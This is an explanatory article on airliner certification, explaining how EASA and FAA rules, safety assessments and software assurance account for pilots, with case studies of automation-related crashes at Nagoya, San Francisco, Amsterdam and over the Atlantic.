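# Certifying pilots and machines as a team in aviation

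## What aviation certifies, and where the pilots come in

An airliner may carry passengers only after a public authority has approved its design by issuing a type certificate. The process of earning one is called type certification. The manufacturer (called the applicant in the rules) shows by analysis and test that the design meets published safety rules, and the authority decides whether the evidence is sufficient. The authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States.

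A type certificate covers an aircraft's design, not the people who will fly it. Pilots hold licences, and to fly an airliner they also need a type rating, an entry on the licence that lets them fly that type after they have trained and passed a check on it. Airlines need a further approval for their crews' procedures and training. An ordinary flight therefore relies on separate approvals of the aeroplane, the pilots and the operator, and none of these covers the crew and the aeroplane as a team.

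EASA's provisions on cockpit equipment, in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* and the paragraphs after it, allow an applicant to assume a qualified crew trained to use the equipment. "Qualified" means only that the crew is permitted to fly the aeroplane under the operating rules. The American text, eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, contains the same assumption. Instructors, in turn, take the certified aeroplane as it is and teach people to fly it.

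There is a decent case for this division. Design, training and procedures each remove some of the risk, and EASA wants a balance between them. If a pilot misunderstands a controller's clearance, for example, that does not mean every aeroplane must carry a text link to the controller. But authorities have in the past accepted design features that they knew contributed to crew error, arguing that training or procedures would compensate. EASA now regards that argument as often inappropriate.

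The approvals also come at different times. A manufacturer may apply for its certificate before anyone has accepted a training programme for the aircraft. EASA then asks the applicant to write down any novel, complex or highly integrated features, along with design assumptions that could affect training time or crew procedures. It also expects coordination with the body that approves operations. This arrangement is sensible, but a manufacturer can't write down assumptions it doesn't know it has made.

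### The rules and who writes them

For large aeroplanes the European rules are EASA's Certification Specifications, CS-25. The American ones are Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the FAA writes. The two share a numbering scheme, and four paragraphs matter most for the crew:

- 25.1302: equipment that the crew uses must let trained, qualified pilots do their tasks safely.
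- 25.1309: the worse the effect of a failure, the less probable the design must make it.
- 25.1322: alerts must reach the crew in a form that suits their urgency.
- 25.1523: the aeroplane must have a stated minimum crew, large enough for the workload.

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes the European and American rulebooks as largely harmonised. That is a fair description of their content, but Europe adopted some of the rules years earlier. It adopted 25.1302 in 2007, and the United States followed in 2013. The gap was much longer for 25.1309. EASA included an advisory working group's changes in the first issue of CS-25, on 17 October 2003, according to an excerpt from the American rulemaking in a record at the US standards institute NIST. The FAA overhauled its own criteria in its August 2024 final rule, *System Safety Assessments*.

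The rules are short. Longer companion documents, which EASA calls acceptable means of compliance (AMC) and the FAA calls advisory circulars (AC), explain how to satisfy them. These documents are not binding, so an applicant may propose another method, and the authority will consider it. Following the guidance does not guarantee approval either. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its circular for 25.1309, the FAA reserves the right to ask for more evidence if it learns that the circular's method would not achieve compliance.

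A project starts with the authority and the applicant agreeing on the certification basis, meaning the regulations that apply plus any special conditions for unusual features. The applicant then proposes how it will show compliance with each. As Rushby explains, the authority approves an autopilot computer or its software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, because the harm a component can do depends on what surrounds it. This reasoning extends only partly to the pilots, although they are also part of the component's surroundings.

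### Severity and probability

The basic unit of analysis in 25.1309 is the failure condition, which is the effect of one or more failures or errors on the aircraft and the people aboard. The definition doesn't specify a cause, so total loss of airspeed information is one failure condition whether ice, wiring or software caused it. Both authorities also count a crew member's omission or wrong action as an "error", so the definition covers the effects of pilots' mistakes.

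Early in the design, the applicant carries out a functional hazard assessment. Engineers go through the functions of the aeroplane and its systems, ask what would happen if each failed or malfunctioned, and grade the result by its effect on the aeroplane, the crew and everyone else. The classes below follow the FAA circular, and the European ones are nearly identical.

| Class | Effect on the aeroplane | Effect on the flight crew | Effect on other people | Acceptable probability per flight hour, by order of magnitude |
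|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety or operational capability | No effect on workload | Inconvenience | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or function | Slight increase in workload | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or function | Discomfort, or a significant increase in workload or in conditions that impair efficiency | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 or less |
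| Hazardous | Large loss of margin or function | Distress or workload so great that the crew may not do its tasks accurately or completely | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Normally loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | Multiple deaths | 1 in a billion or less |

Each probability is a fleet-wide average, calculated by dividing the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the working lives of all aeroplanes of the type by the total hours they will fly. For minor conditions, the number is only a reference and the applicant need not calculate anything. Catastrophic conditions require a calculation, and the design must also not allow any single failure to cause one, however reliable the part. The system safety assessment is the full analysis in which the applicant shows that the design meets these targets.

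In the crew column, the line between major and hazardous is partly a judgement about people. A failure is major if it would leave the pilots with significantly more to do. It is hazardous if it would leave them with so much to do that they couldn't be relied on to do it properly, and the system then has to be a hundred times less likely to fail that way. Classing a failure as major because of an optimistic view of what pilots can cope with therefore makes the engineering requirement a hundred times looser. The FAA lets applicants make the assessment from service experience, from engineering and operational judgement, or by reasoning down from each function. It adds that complex cases may need tests or simulation to validate the class.

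The figure of one in a billion has a rather homely origin. EASA gives the derivation. In the historical record a serious accident from operational or airframe causes happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of these. New designs should do no worse, which gives a ceiling of one serious accident from systems per ten million hours. Nobody can check that ceiling until every system on the aeroplane has gone through the analysis together, so the rule-makers assumed, in EASA's own word "arbitrarily", that an aeroplane has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and they shared the allowance out equally:

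10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

Rushby derives the same limit another way. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If none of a hundred conditions is to occur in that time, the probability of each must again stay near 10⁻⁹ per hour. He also points out that recent types sell in the thousands, fly more and last longer. A thousand aircraft on the same schedule fly about 100 million hours, so a hundred conditions exactly at the limit would produce about ten catastrophes over the life of the fleet. Newer aircraft have a better safety record than these calculations assume, which suggests that most of the safety comes from something other than the limit.

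As its derivation shows, the target covers accidents that start in the aircraft's systems. EASA notes in the same material that analysts have identified crew performance and error as significant factors in a majority of accidents to large aeroplanes. The two proportions overlap, since a single accident can involve both a system failure and a crew error. There is no corresponding numerical target for the crew's share.

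Pilots affect the probability calculations indirectly, through latent failures, which are failures nobody has noticed. A latent failure is dangerous because a second failure may occur before anyone finds the first. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the applicant must first show that further protection is impractical, and must then limit the probability of both the hidden failure and the second one. In the FAA's example, a hidden failure with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a second failure with a rate of one in a million per hour give a combined rate of one in a billion per hour. A cockpit indication can shorten the time a failure stays hidden from months to moments, but only if someone in the cockpit notices it.

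### Why software gets a grade instead of a failure rate

Engineers can count how often pumps and valves wear out, but software does not wear out. It fails because someone specified, designed or wrote it wrongly, and every copy has the flaw from the first day, though it causes a failure only in certain circumstances. As a result, according to Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. The FAA also observes that exhaustive testing of a complex or highly integrated system is impossible when engineers cannot determine all the states it may enter, and impractical when the number of tests is too large.

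The authorities accept development assurance in its place, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The development assurance level (DAL) sets how rigorous this work must be, according to how severe the effects of a failure could be. Level A applies where failure could contribute to a catastrophic condition, B a hazardous one, C a major one and D a minor one. Level E applies where failure has no safety effect. Engineers first assign a level to a function, then an item development assurance level (IDAL) to each piece of hardware or software within it. An item may receive a lower level than its function if the architecture justifies it, for instance because an independent item guards against the same error.

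The standard for software is DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in December 2011 (FAA, *DO-178B/C Differences Tool*, 2014). Applicants in Europe use it through EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. DO-178C lists objectives rather than prescribing how to write a program. The objectives include that plans exist, that reviewers have checked the requirements, and that each line of code traces back to a requirement and forward to a test. Rushby counted 66 objectives in DO-178B. Level A software had to meet all of them, Level B 65, Level C 57 and Level D 28. At every level, people independent of the development team had to do some of the work.

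The tolerable failure rate differs by a factor of a hundred between catastrophic and hazardous conditions, but the number of objectives differs by only one, which looks odd. Rushby calls the general problem a conundrum. The probability targets are failure rates, but the evidence concerns correctness, and it isn't clear why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate.

Rushby's preferred answer, which he credits to Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, relies on the idea of perfect software, meaning software that would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor can have a degree of belief that it is, and more assurance work should strengthen that belief. Since perfect software never fails, the probability of failure is the probability that the software is imperfect multiplied by the probability that imperfect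 software fails. More assurance lowers the first of these probabilities. This makes sense of the practice, though it rests on a subjective probability, and Rushby remarks that the question has received little attention.

The practice still has a good record. Rushby reported in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. He partly credits factors outside the standard, such as honest accident investigation, slow change between aircraft generations, and a small number of experienced firms.

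He also says that most software errors come from incorrect requirements. Development assurance is good at establishing that code meets its requirements, but much weaker at establishing that those requirements are right. If a requirement is based on a mistaken belief about what pilots will notice or how quickly they will act, Level A work can produce software that correctly implements the flawed requirement.

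### The machine, the pilot, and the two together

The approvals rest on evidence about different things. Failure rates and development assurance concern the machine's performance alone. A licence check or type-rating test is evidence about the pilot's performance in a known aircraft, usually in a simulator, with an examiner watching and failures she has good reason to expect. Passengers depend on how the pilot and machine perform together. That includes how often an ordinary crew notices a particular system failure and corrects it in time when it happens at an awkward moment on an otherwise uneventful flight.

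Reliable equipment and skilled pilots do not guarantee that the two will work well together. A very reliable system gives its pilots little practice with its failures, and even a skilled pilot can be slow to recognise a failure that the design presents badly. Certification does consider pilots and equipment together, most directly under 25.1302, which requires the applicant to show that trained crews can use the installed equipment. But the resulting finding is about the design, and it relies on assumptions that the applicant is allowed to make about the crew. In the safety assessment, once specialists judge that pilots will recognise a failure and can deal with it without excessive workload, the analysis treats the correct response as accomplished and assigns it no probability.

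## How crews and automation have failed together

When specialists assume that the crew will respond correctly, they are predicting how people will behave, and accident investigators can sometimes check that prediction. The four aeroplanes that crashed in the accidents described here were certified and flown by licensed crews. Their autopilots and autothrottles (which set engine power) worked as designed, given the inputs they received.

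A psychologist had described the underlying problem years before any of the four took off.

### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argues that designers who think the human operator is unreliable automate as much as they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. The operator nearly always still has to check that the automation is working and take over when it isn't.

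Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator changes a process with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform more like a novice again. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, and the job demands more skill than usual.

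Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has to act quickly after a long spell of monitoring has no such time to prepare and must decide with very little information.

Monitoring automation is also difficult. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even motivated people couldn't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She pointed out that if engineers install a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, so nobody sees the trend until it can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic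 systems to "fail obviously".

The last of her ironies is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may require the greatest investment in training the human. Airlines face commercial pressure to invest less. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, reported that training managers complained of having too little time to teach the systems. When training improved, airlines tended to use the gain to shorten courses rather than to produce better pilots.

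Bainbridge's paper is an argument and gives no failure rates. Airlines can also use several of her remedies, such as regular hands-on control and simulator practice. But pilots can't use simulators to rehearse faults that nobody has thought of, and the easiest remedy for a plant, shutting it down, isn't available to an aircraft in flight.

### Automation surprise and mode awareness

Woods and Sarter gave the name "automation surprise" to situations in which the automation does something the crew didn't expect, or fails to do something they did expect. It begins with a gap between what the crew think they have set up and what the automation is set up to do. The gap may come from a wrong input or from a change the automation makes on its own. According to Woods and Sarter, crews generally discover the gap when the aeroplane does something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it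 should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. By then there may be little time to recover.

They found the risk greatest when three things happen together: the automation acts without having just been instructed to, the pilots don't fully understand how it works, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Most such surprises involve modes, the settings that determine what the automation controls and how it treats the pilot's inputs. Modern airliners have many modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five methods of changing altitude through the flight management system, the computer that can steer an airliner along a programmed route from take-off to landing. They defined mode awareness as a supervisor's ability "to track and to anticipate the behavior of automated systems". Anticipating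 is harder than tracking, and a pilot who doesn't expect a mode change may never look at the display that shows it.

Earlier research on modes dealt with simple devices such as word processors, where forgetting the mode caused an error only when the user pressed something. When automation can change modes by itself, a pilot can also err by failing to intervene when needed.

The 1990 crash at Bangalore was an early example. In the "open descent" mode, the engines went to idle and the automation held the selected speed by lowering the nose. Pilots could enter this mode in at least three ways, one of them indirect. Selecting a lower altitude would trigger it if the aeroplane was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't know he was inside that band, so he had no reason to check for a mode change. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered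 what had happened.

To examine the problem under controlled conditions, the two researchers asked twenty airline pilots to fly a mission in a part-task simulator, which reproduces only some of an aeroplane's systems. The scenario contained events chosen to probe the pilots' knowledge of the automation:

- **An aborted take-off.** Thirteen of the twenty didn't realise that the autothrottle was controlling the engines, so they failed to disconnect it. Only four managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those said that he was following standard procedure without understanding what the system was doing.
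- **An order to break off an automatic approach to avoid a collision.** Most pilots knew only one of the several ways to leave the approach mode. Fourteen also "knew" at least one way that was inappropriate and could have delayed them.
- **Loss of the radio signal that guides the descent.** About half were unaware of what the loss would do to the automation, and many had trouble even noticing that it had happened.

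Some of the pilots who made mistakes in the aborted take-off could describe the modes correctly afterwards. They had the knowledge but couldn't use it at the time, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a written examination to establish that a crew understands a system. The study included only twenty pilots, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. The results are good evidence that trained pilots can misunderstand certified automation, but they don't reliably show how often this happens on an ordinary flight.

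### Crew and autopilot working against each other: Nagoya, 1994

China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600, crashed while landing at Nagoya on 26 April 1994, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard. Two control surfaces at the tail were central to the accident. The horizontal stabiliser is the whole tailplane, which pivots slowly to keep the aeroplane in balance. The elevators are hinged to its rear edge and respond directly to the pilot's control wheel. The stabiliser is about three times the size of the elevators and has much more effect per degree of movement.

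Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorders (times are in UTC):

- **11:14:05.** The first officer, flying by hand at about 1,070 feet, accidentally triggers the go lever. This selects go-around mode, meant for abandoning a landing and climbing away. Engine power rises.
- **11:14:18.** With go-around mode still active, somebody engages both autopilots. The first officer is pushing the wheel forward to get back down to the approach path. The autopilots move the stabiliser the other way, and in about 18 seconds it is close to its nose-up limit.
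- **11:14:49.** The first officer disconnects the autopilots. The stabiliser stays where it is. Two seconds later he tells the captain that he still can't push the nose down.
- **11:14:57.** An automatic protection against stalling (the loss of lift that occurs when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle) increases engine power. With the tail so far out of balance, the extra power pitches the nose up further.
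- **11:15:03.** The captain takes over, and eight seconds later he gives up the landing. The aeroplane climbs steeply, with its nose at one point more than 40 degrees above the horizon, loses speed and stalls.
- **11:15:45.** It hits the ground, 100 seconds after the first officer touched the lever.

The mode display showed go-around throughout the struggle, and the captain told the first officer so twice. No alert warned either of them that the stabiliser was moving against the elevators. The captain may not have known that the autopilots were on, or he may have thought that the first officer had cancelled go-around mode. Or he may have thought that a pilot could overpower the autopilot, as his experience on the Boeing 747 had led him to expect. The A300 did let pilots assist the autopilot by hand in some phases of an approach, which the Commission thought could have encouraged the mistake.

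The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve causal factors in design, training and procedure. A pilot could trigger the go lever during normal use of the thrust levers, there was no direct warning of the imbalance, and the stall protection made it worse. The captain took over too late, and the two pilots coordinated badly. Neither sufficiently understood the automation, partly because the manufacturer's manual described it unclearly.

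According to the training records, the first officer had attended a simulator course whose checklist included a demonstration of autopilot misuse during a go-around, and the instructor had ticked the item. Investigators couldn't establish what the demonstration consisted of. The captain's course checklist did not include the item, and the simulator he used reportedly did not reproduce the override behaviour in that mode.

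Airbus already knew about the hazard. Crews working against the autopilot had caused similar imbalances in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993 the manufacturer issued a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet if a pilot pushed or pulled the wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force. It classed the change as "recommended" rather than "mandatory". China Airlines decided to fit it whenever a flight control computer next went for repair, but no computer did so in the ten months before the accident.

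After the crash, the French authority ordered the change within 24 months and the FAA within 60 days. The Commission also asked France to review the automatic flight system with Airbus, considering how pilots think and behave in an emergency. It judged that routine training could not fully prepare a crew for such situations. That comes close to rejecting the old argument that training will compensate for a known design weakness.

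### A hidden change of mode: San Francisco, 2013

At Nagoya, the pilots and the autopilot were making opposing control inputs. On Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco on 6 July 2013, the crew assumed the automation was still controlling airspeed when it had stopped.

The aeroplane was too high, so the pilot flying, an experienced captain who was new to the 777, selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. The crew had already set a higher altitude in case of a go-around, so the aeroplane began to climb towards it. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. When a pilot does this in flight level change, the 777's autothrottle enters a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot has put them and does not maintain the selected speed.

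The mode display showed the change, but the pilot believed that the autothrottle would maintain the speed, and nobody corrected him. The speed fell more than 30 knots below the target of 137 knots. The mode had changed over a minute before impact, but the crew began a go-around only in the last few seconds, and the tail struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people aboard died.

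In 2014, the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident mainly to the crew's mismanagement of the descent and poor monitoring of airspeed. It also listed contributing factors, including the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, inadequate descriptions of them in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, and the pilot's lack of practice at planning and flying visual approaches. The crew should have been watching the speed, but the design of the automation gave them a reason to think they didn't need to.

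### A silent sensor fault: Amsterdam, 2009

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Schiphol. Nine people died, including the three pilots. The captain was instructing a first officer who was gaining experience on the route, and a third pilot was observing.

The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traced the accident to a reading of minus 8 feet from the left radio altimeter, one of two on the aeroplane that measure height above the ground. The system treated the reading as valid. The autothrottle used the left altimeter, while the autopilot in use relied on the right one, which was correct. So when the aeroplane began to follow the glide path (the ideal descent path to the runway), the autothrottle reduced the engines to idle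 for a touchdown, as it normally does below 27 feet. The autopilot held the glide path by raising the nose as the speed fell.

The automation camouflaged the problem, as Bainbridge had described. One part of it compensated for another, which kept the flight path looking right for a while but made the aeroplane lose speed.

The displays contained several clues. The captain's screen showed the false height, and both screens showed RETARD, the name of the landing mode. As the aeroplane passed 750 feet, its speed fell below the selected 144 knots. At 126 knots the frame of the speed indicator changed colour and began to flash. The pilots were still working through the landing checklist and responded to none of this until the stick shaker went off at 460 feet. The stick shaker vibrates the control column shortly before a stall. On a normal approach, an airliner takes about 25 seconds to descend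 from 750 feet to 460.

Even then the crew could have recovered. The first officer pushed the column and the thrust levers forward. The captain then took control, which probably interrupted him, and the autothrottle, still connected, pulled the levers back to idle. The autothrottle was also disconnected when the captain took over, but nobody immediately selected power. Full power came nine seconds after the first warning. By then the aeroplane had stalled and was about 350 feet above the ground.

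The Dutch Safety Board attributed a large part of the accident to the crew, who failed to monitor speed and attitude and did not carry out the stall recovery correctly. They also continued the approach even though the airline's procedures required a go-around in poor visibility if they hadn't finished preparing for landing by 1,000 feet. But the Board found that the pilots could not have known that the autothrottle was using the false height. Their manuals contained no procedure for errors in the radio altimeter system, and their training was not detailed enough for them to understand the significance of such errors.

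In 2004 Boeing had warned crews not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for approach and landing when a radio altimeter was out of order. The warning was in the guide that crews and mechanics consult before departure, but not in the checklists for use in flight. Boeing explained this partly by saying that such a checklist needs a readily identifiable failure, one that triggers an alert. This fault triggered none. That is a sound reason not to write a checklist, but the crew had no alert, checklist or explanation. The Board thought Boeing should have told pilots about the problem in some other way in 2004.

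The data recorders showed that this aeroplane's altimeter had also malfunctioned twice before, according to AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say*. The balance of blame remains in dispute. According to a 2020 *New York Times* investigation, summarised in Wikipedia's *Turkish Airlines Flight 1951*, the Dutch investigators excluded or played down criticisms of Boeing under pressure from the company and US officials. If so, the published findings understate the role of design.

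### A sudden handover: the Atlantic, 2009

On Air France flight 447, unlike in the Amsterdam accident, the automation detected bad data and gave control back to the pilots, as its designers intended. The Airbus A330 was cruising at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot and autothrust disconnected and the flight controls reverted to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

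One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the aeroplane climbed, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute. It later stopped, although the aeroplane was still stalled, because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the readings. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. The aeroplane hit the sea less than three minutes later, and all 228 people aboard died.

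France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 report that the crew never recognised the stall. They did not use the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and the co-pilots had not been trained to use it, or to fly the aeroplane by hand, at high altitude. The bureau also pointed to the aeroplane's design, which gave no clear indication that the speeds disagreed and displayed guidance that may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up.

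This accident fits Bainbridge's argument best. The pilots had to use a skill that almost no pilot gets to practise while cruising on autopilot, and they had to use it at once, in the dark, with conflicting information. They had a little over four minutes, far longer than the crew at Amsterdam, but the extra time was of little use because they had misunderstood the situation.

### What a test of the machine alone could have found

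Engineers could have found the Amsterdam fault without a pilot in the room. Feed a false height of minus 8 feet into the left altimeter during an approach, and the autothrottle will idle the engines while the autopilot raises the nose. How severe they judged the result would still depend on whether they expected the crew to notice the falling speed. (False data from a single sensor also set off the 737 MAX accidents.)

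For Air France 447, testing the airspeed probes in ice crystals could have revealed the loss of airspeed data, and reviewing the stall-warning logic could have revealed that the warning would stop and restart. Neither would have shown that a qualified pilot would pull the nose up and hold it there.

Calculation could have predicted only part of the Nagoya accident. It would show the stabiliser running to its limit if a pilot kept pushing the wheel with the autopilot in go-around mode, but an engineer would first have to think of a pilot doing that. Three crews had done it by 1991, although it would be natural to object that no trained pilot would.

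The San Francisco crash is the hardest case. No component failed, and the autothrottle worked as designed. The weakness was that one of its modes behaved differently from what a reasonably trained pilot expected, which a test can reveal only if it includes pilots. The software assurance that certification relies on would have passed the system, and correctly by its own criteria.

### The pattern across many events

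Four accidents chosen because they are instructive cannot establish how common these failures are. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA abstract from the period, mentions four then-recent airline accidents with mode-related problems, all in highly automated aircraft. That is enough to show that such problems were not an isolated event, but not enough to estimate how often they occurred.

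Woods and Sarter described the wider evidence as a funnel. Researchers who watch crews in full simulations see many breakdowns between pilots and automation. In airline service the same breakdowns occur occasionally, mostly without significant consequences. A small number end in near misses or accidents, usually because something else is also wrong, such as fatigue or weak teamwork. Each accident then seems fixable with its own small repair, such as moving a display, adding a bulletin or revising a checklist. Woods and Sarter thought these repairs might help a little but would miss the common cause, which was that nobody had coordinated design, training, procedures and certification well enough.

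Both researchers had served on an FAA team that examined the question across the industry. The team's 1996 report found weaknesses in how crews understood and managed automation and in their awareness of what the aeroplane was doing. It made 51 recommendations. Some of the work that followed led to 25.1302, the present rule on equipment for the crew.

In 2013, seventeen years after the first report, a working group of the FAA and industry returned to the subject. It drew on 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 incident reports from pilots, and observers' records of more than 9,000 airline flights. Crews were still confusing modes and misprogramming flight management computers, and the group was also concerned about their hand flying. It made 18 recommendations. The recurrence is hard to attribute to one manufacturer or a few poor airlines. But incident reports come from people who choose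 to write them, and accident files contain only flights that went wrong, so neither shows how likely a crew is to mishandle a particular failure.

The same working group found that pilots regularly deal with risks that the rest of the system has let through, though accident files contain almost no record of this. Woods and Sarter similarly argued that clumsy designs cause few accidents largely because pilots and airlines learn to work around them, for instance by avoiding certain modes. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge about four decades later, calls human variability "an indispensable asset" without which few of the usual human factors remedies would work. On this view, the variability that lets one crew misread a mode also lets another compensate for a badly designed one, so an engineer who tries to prevent the misreading may also remove some of the crew's ability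 to compensate.

### The accidents that did not happen

There is also a strong case for automation. It flies more precisely than people do, doesn't tire, and frees the crew to think about weather, traffic and fuel. Woods and Sarter, who were critical of cockpit automation, accepted that new technology had improved both safety and economy. Accidents that automation prevents usually go unreported, so a list of crashes makes automation look worse than it is.

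The usual evidence that automation has made flying safer comes from comparing generations of aircraft. Airbus's published accident statistics divide jet airliners into four generations: the early jets, a second group with more integrated autopilots, a third with electronic displays and flight management systems, and a fourth with computerised flight controls that keep the aeroplane within safe limits. Over their service lives, each generation has had a lower rate of fatal accidents per flight than the one before. Anyone who proposes solving the problem by removing automation has to account for that record.

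The comparison does not show how much of the improvement is due to automation. Newer jets also have better engines, and many have flown only since ground-proximity warnings, air traffic control and crew training improved. Old aircraft often end up with poorer operators or on harder routes. The average is also of little use for judging a particular design. A generation can be safer overall and still contain a mode that misleads pilots. The A300, for example, flew for years with an autopilot that a crew could struggle against until the aircraft stalled.

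Accident rates have one advantage over most of the evidence in a certification file, because they measure crews and machines together, in real weather, with ordinary pilots. But they become available only after the aeroplanes have been carrying passengers for years.

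## Claiming credit for the pilot in a safety assessment

A manufacturer has to decide how far to rely on pilots while the aeroplane is still a design, before accident rates are available. It does this in the safety assessment for 25.1309. If it counts on the crew to notice a failure and respond correctly, it is claiming pilot credit, and the design has to do less on its own.

In a hypothetical fuel system fault, two valves fail together and fuel flows steadily into a tank the engines can't draw from. If a pilot responds to the alert by closing a third valve in time, the loss stops, and the flight diverts with less fuel than planned and a busy crew. Otherwise, both engines eventually stop. Whether the fault leads to a diversion or a crash depends on the pilots, but the applicant has to grade its severity before any pilot has faced it.

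### How the crew lowers the severity grade

Engineers first consider the crew in the functional hazard assessment, when they grade the effects of the fuel fault. EASA and the FAA both expect them to consider what could make the effects worse, such as bad weather or a long way to the nearest airport, and what could make them milder, such as a second system that does the same job or a crew that recognises the failure and acts.

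The grade therefore reflects how the crew is expected to handle the fault. The fuel fault is graded major because the crew is expected to help, and it would be catastrophic if they didn't.

Reclassifying a failure condition from catastrophic to major relaxes several requirements. The acceptable rate rises by a factor of 10,000, from one per billion flight hours to one per 100,000. The ban on single failures no longer applies, and software that could contribute to the failure needs Level C assurance instead of Level A. If a similar system has a good service record on other aeroplanes, the FAA will usually accept that record and a design review for a major condition, whereas a catastrophic one normally needs a detailed safety analysis.

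The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the circular that accompanies its 2024 rule, limits this use of the crew in two ways. Applicants should not use crew action in place of appropriate system design, and they should consider what happens if the crew does nothing or responds late. If the result would be severe, the aeroplane may have to warn the crew, and the applicant must evaluate how the crew would respond. The usual remedy for a possible lack of response is therefore a better warning, and the applicant can keep the milder grade.

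EASA observes that the number of failure conditions requiring more than an instinctive response may affect how well a crew can be expected to perform. Specialists who assess one system at a time may find it reasonable to rely on the pilots in each case but never consider the combined demand on them.

### How the crew enters the fault tree

Once engineers have graded a condition, they have to show that it is rare enough. For severe conditions they often use a fault tree, a diagram with the bad outcome at the top and the events that could produce it below. If any one of several events would be enough, they join the events with an OR gate and add the probabilities, which is approximately correct when the probabilities are small. If all the events must happen together, they use an AND gate and multiply the probabilities, provided the events are independent.

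For the fuel fault, the top event is that both engines run out of usable fuel. An AND gate beneath it joins two branches: fuel flows into the wrong tank, and the crew doesn't stop it. The valve failures go under the first branch. The second branch splits into two possible causes, either that the alert didn't work or that the crew didn't respond to it properly.

Engineers can estimate how often the alert will fail from the failure rates of its parts. When they claim credit for the pilot, they assume the crew will always respond to the alert, so they leave the crew's failure to respond out of the fault tree.

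Crew checks can also reduce the probability of a hidden failure. If a backup valve fails once in 100,000 hours and nobody checks it for 1,000 hours, the chance that it has failed by the end is about 1 in 100. If pilots test it before every five-hour flight, the chance falls to about 1 in 20,000. Both authorities allow credit for such checks but consider them a poor substitute for automatic monitoring where such monitoring is practical.

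### The conditions for taking credit

An applicant who relies on crew action must verify three things, which are almost the same in the European and American texts. The system must provide the indication in the flight phases and conditions where the fault can occur, the crew must recognise it, and there must be a reasonable expectation that they will complete the action successfully and in time. At Amsterdam, the faulty altimeter set off no alert, so any reliance on the crew to identify the false height would have failed the first requirement.

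Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists are supposed to make these checks together, using service experience and considering what would follow if the crew omitted the action or got it wrong. They look at several matters:

- **Information.** An alert should be timely, obvious, clear and unambiguous, and should come while the crew can still do something about the problem.
- **Complexity.** Closing one labelled valve is easier to rely on than working out which of several systems is giving false data.
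- **Time.** The FAA now lists pilot response time beside information and complexity. EASA covers it in its guidance on severity, where it asks whether the crew can respond soon enough.
- **Other duties.** The response must not jeopardise the crew's other safety tasks.
- **Skill and strength.** It must not require exceptional amounts of either. A recovery that only a gifted test pilot could fly earns no credit.

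EASA's rules on fuel indication are an example of the information condition. The aeroplane must alert the crew to abnormal transfer between tanks, trapped fuel, leaks and low fuel, and the crew must have a procedure for each. The low-fuel alert must come when enough fuel remains for 30 minutes at cruise, and a single failure must not disable both this alert and the quantity display for the same tank. EASA wrote this guidance because engines had come close to fuel starvation in flight.

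The applicant must also make sure that the approved flight manual contains the actions on which the assessment relies. EASA exempts actions that count as normal airmanship. This sensibly keeps obvious instructions out of the manual, but some assumptions about pilots may never be given to them in writing.

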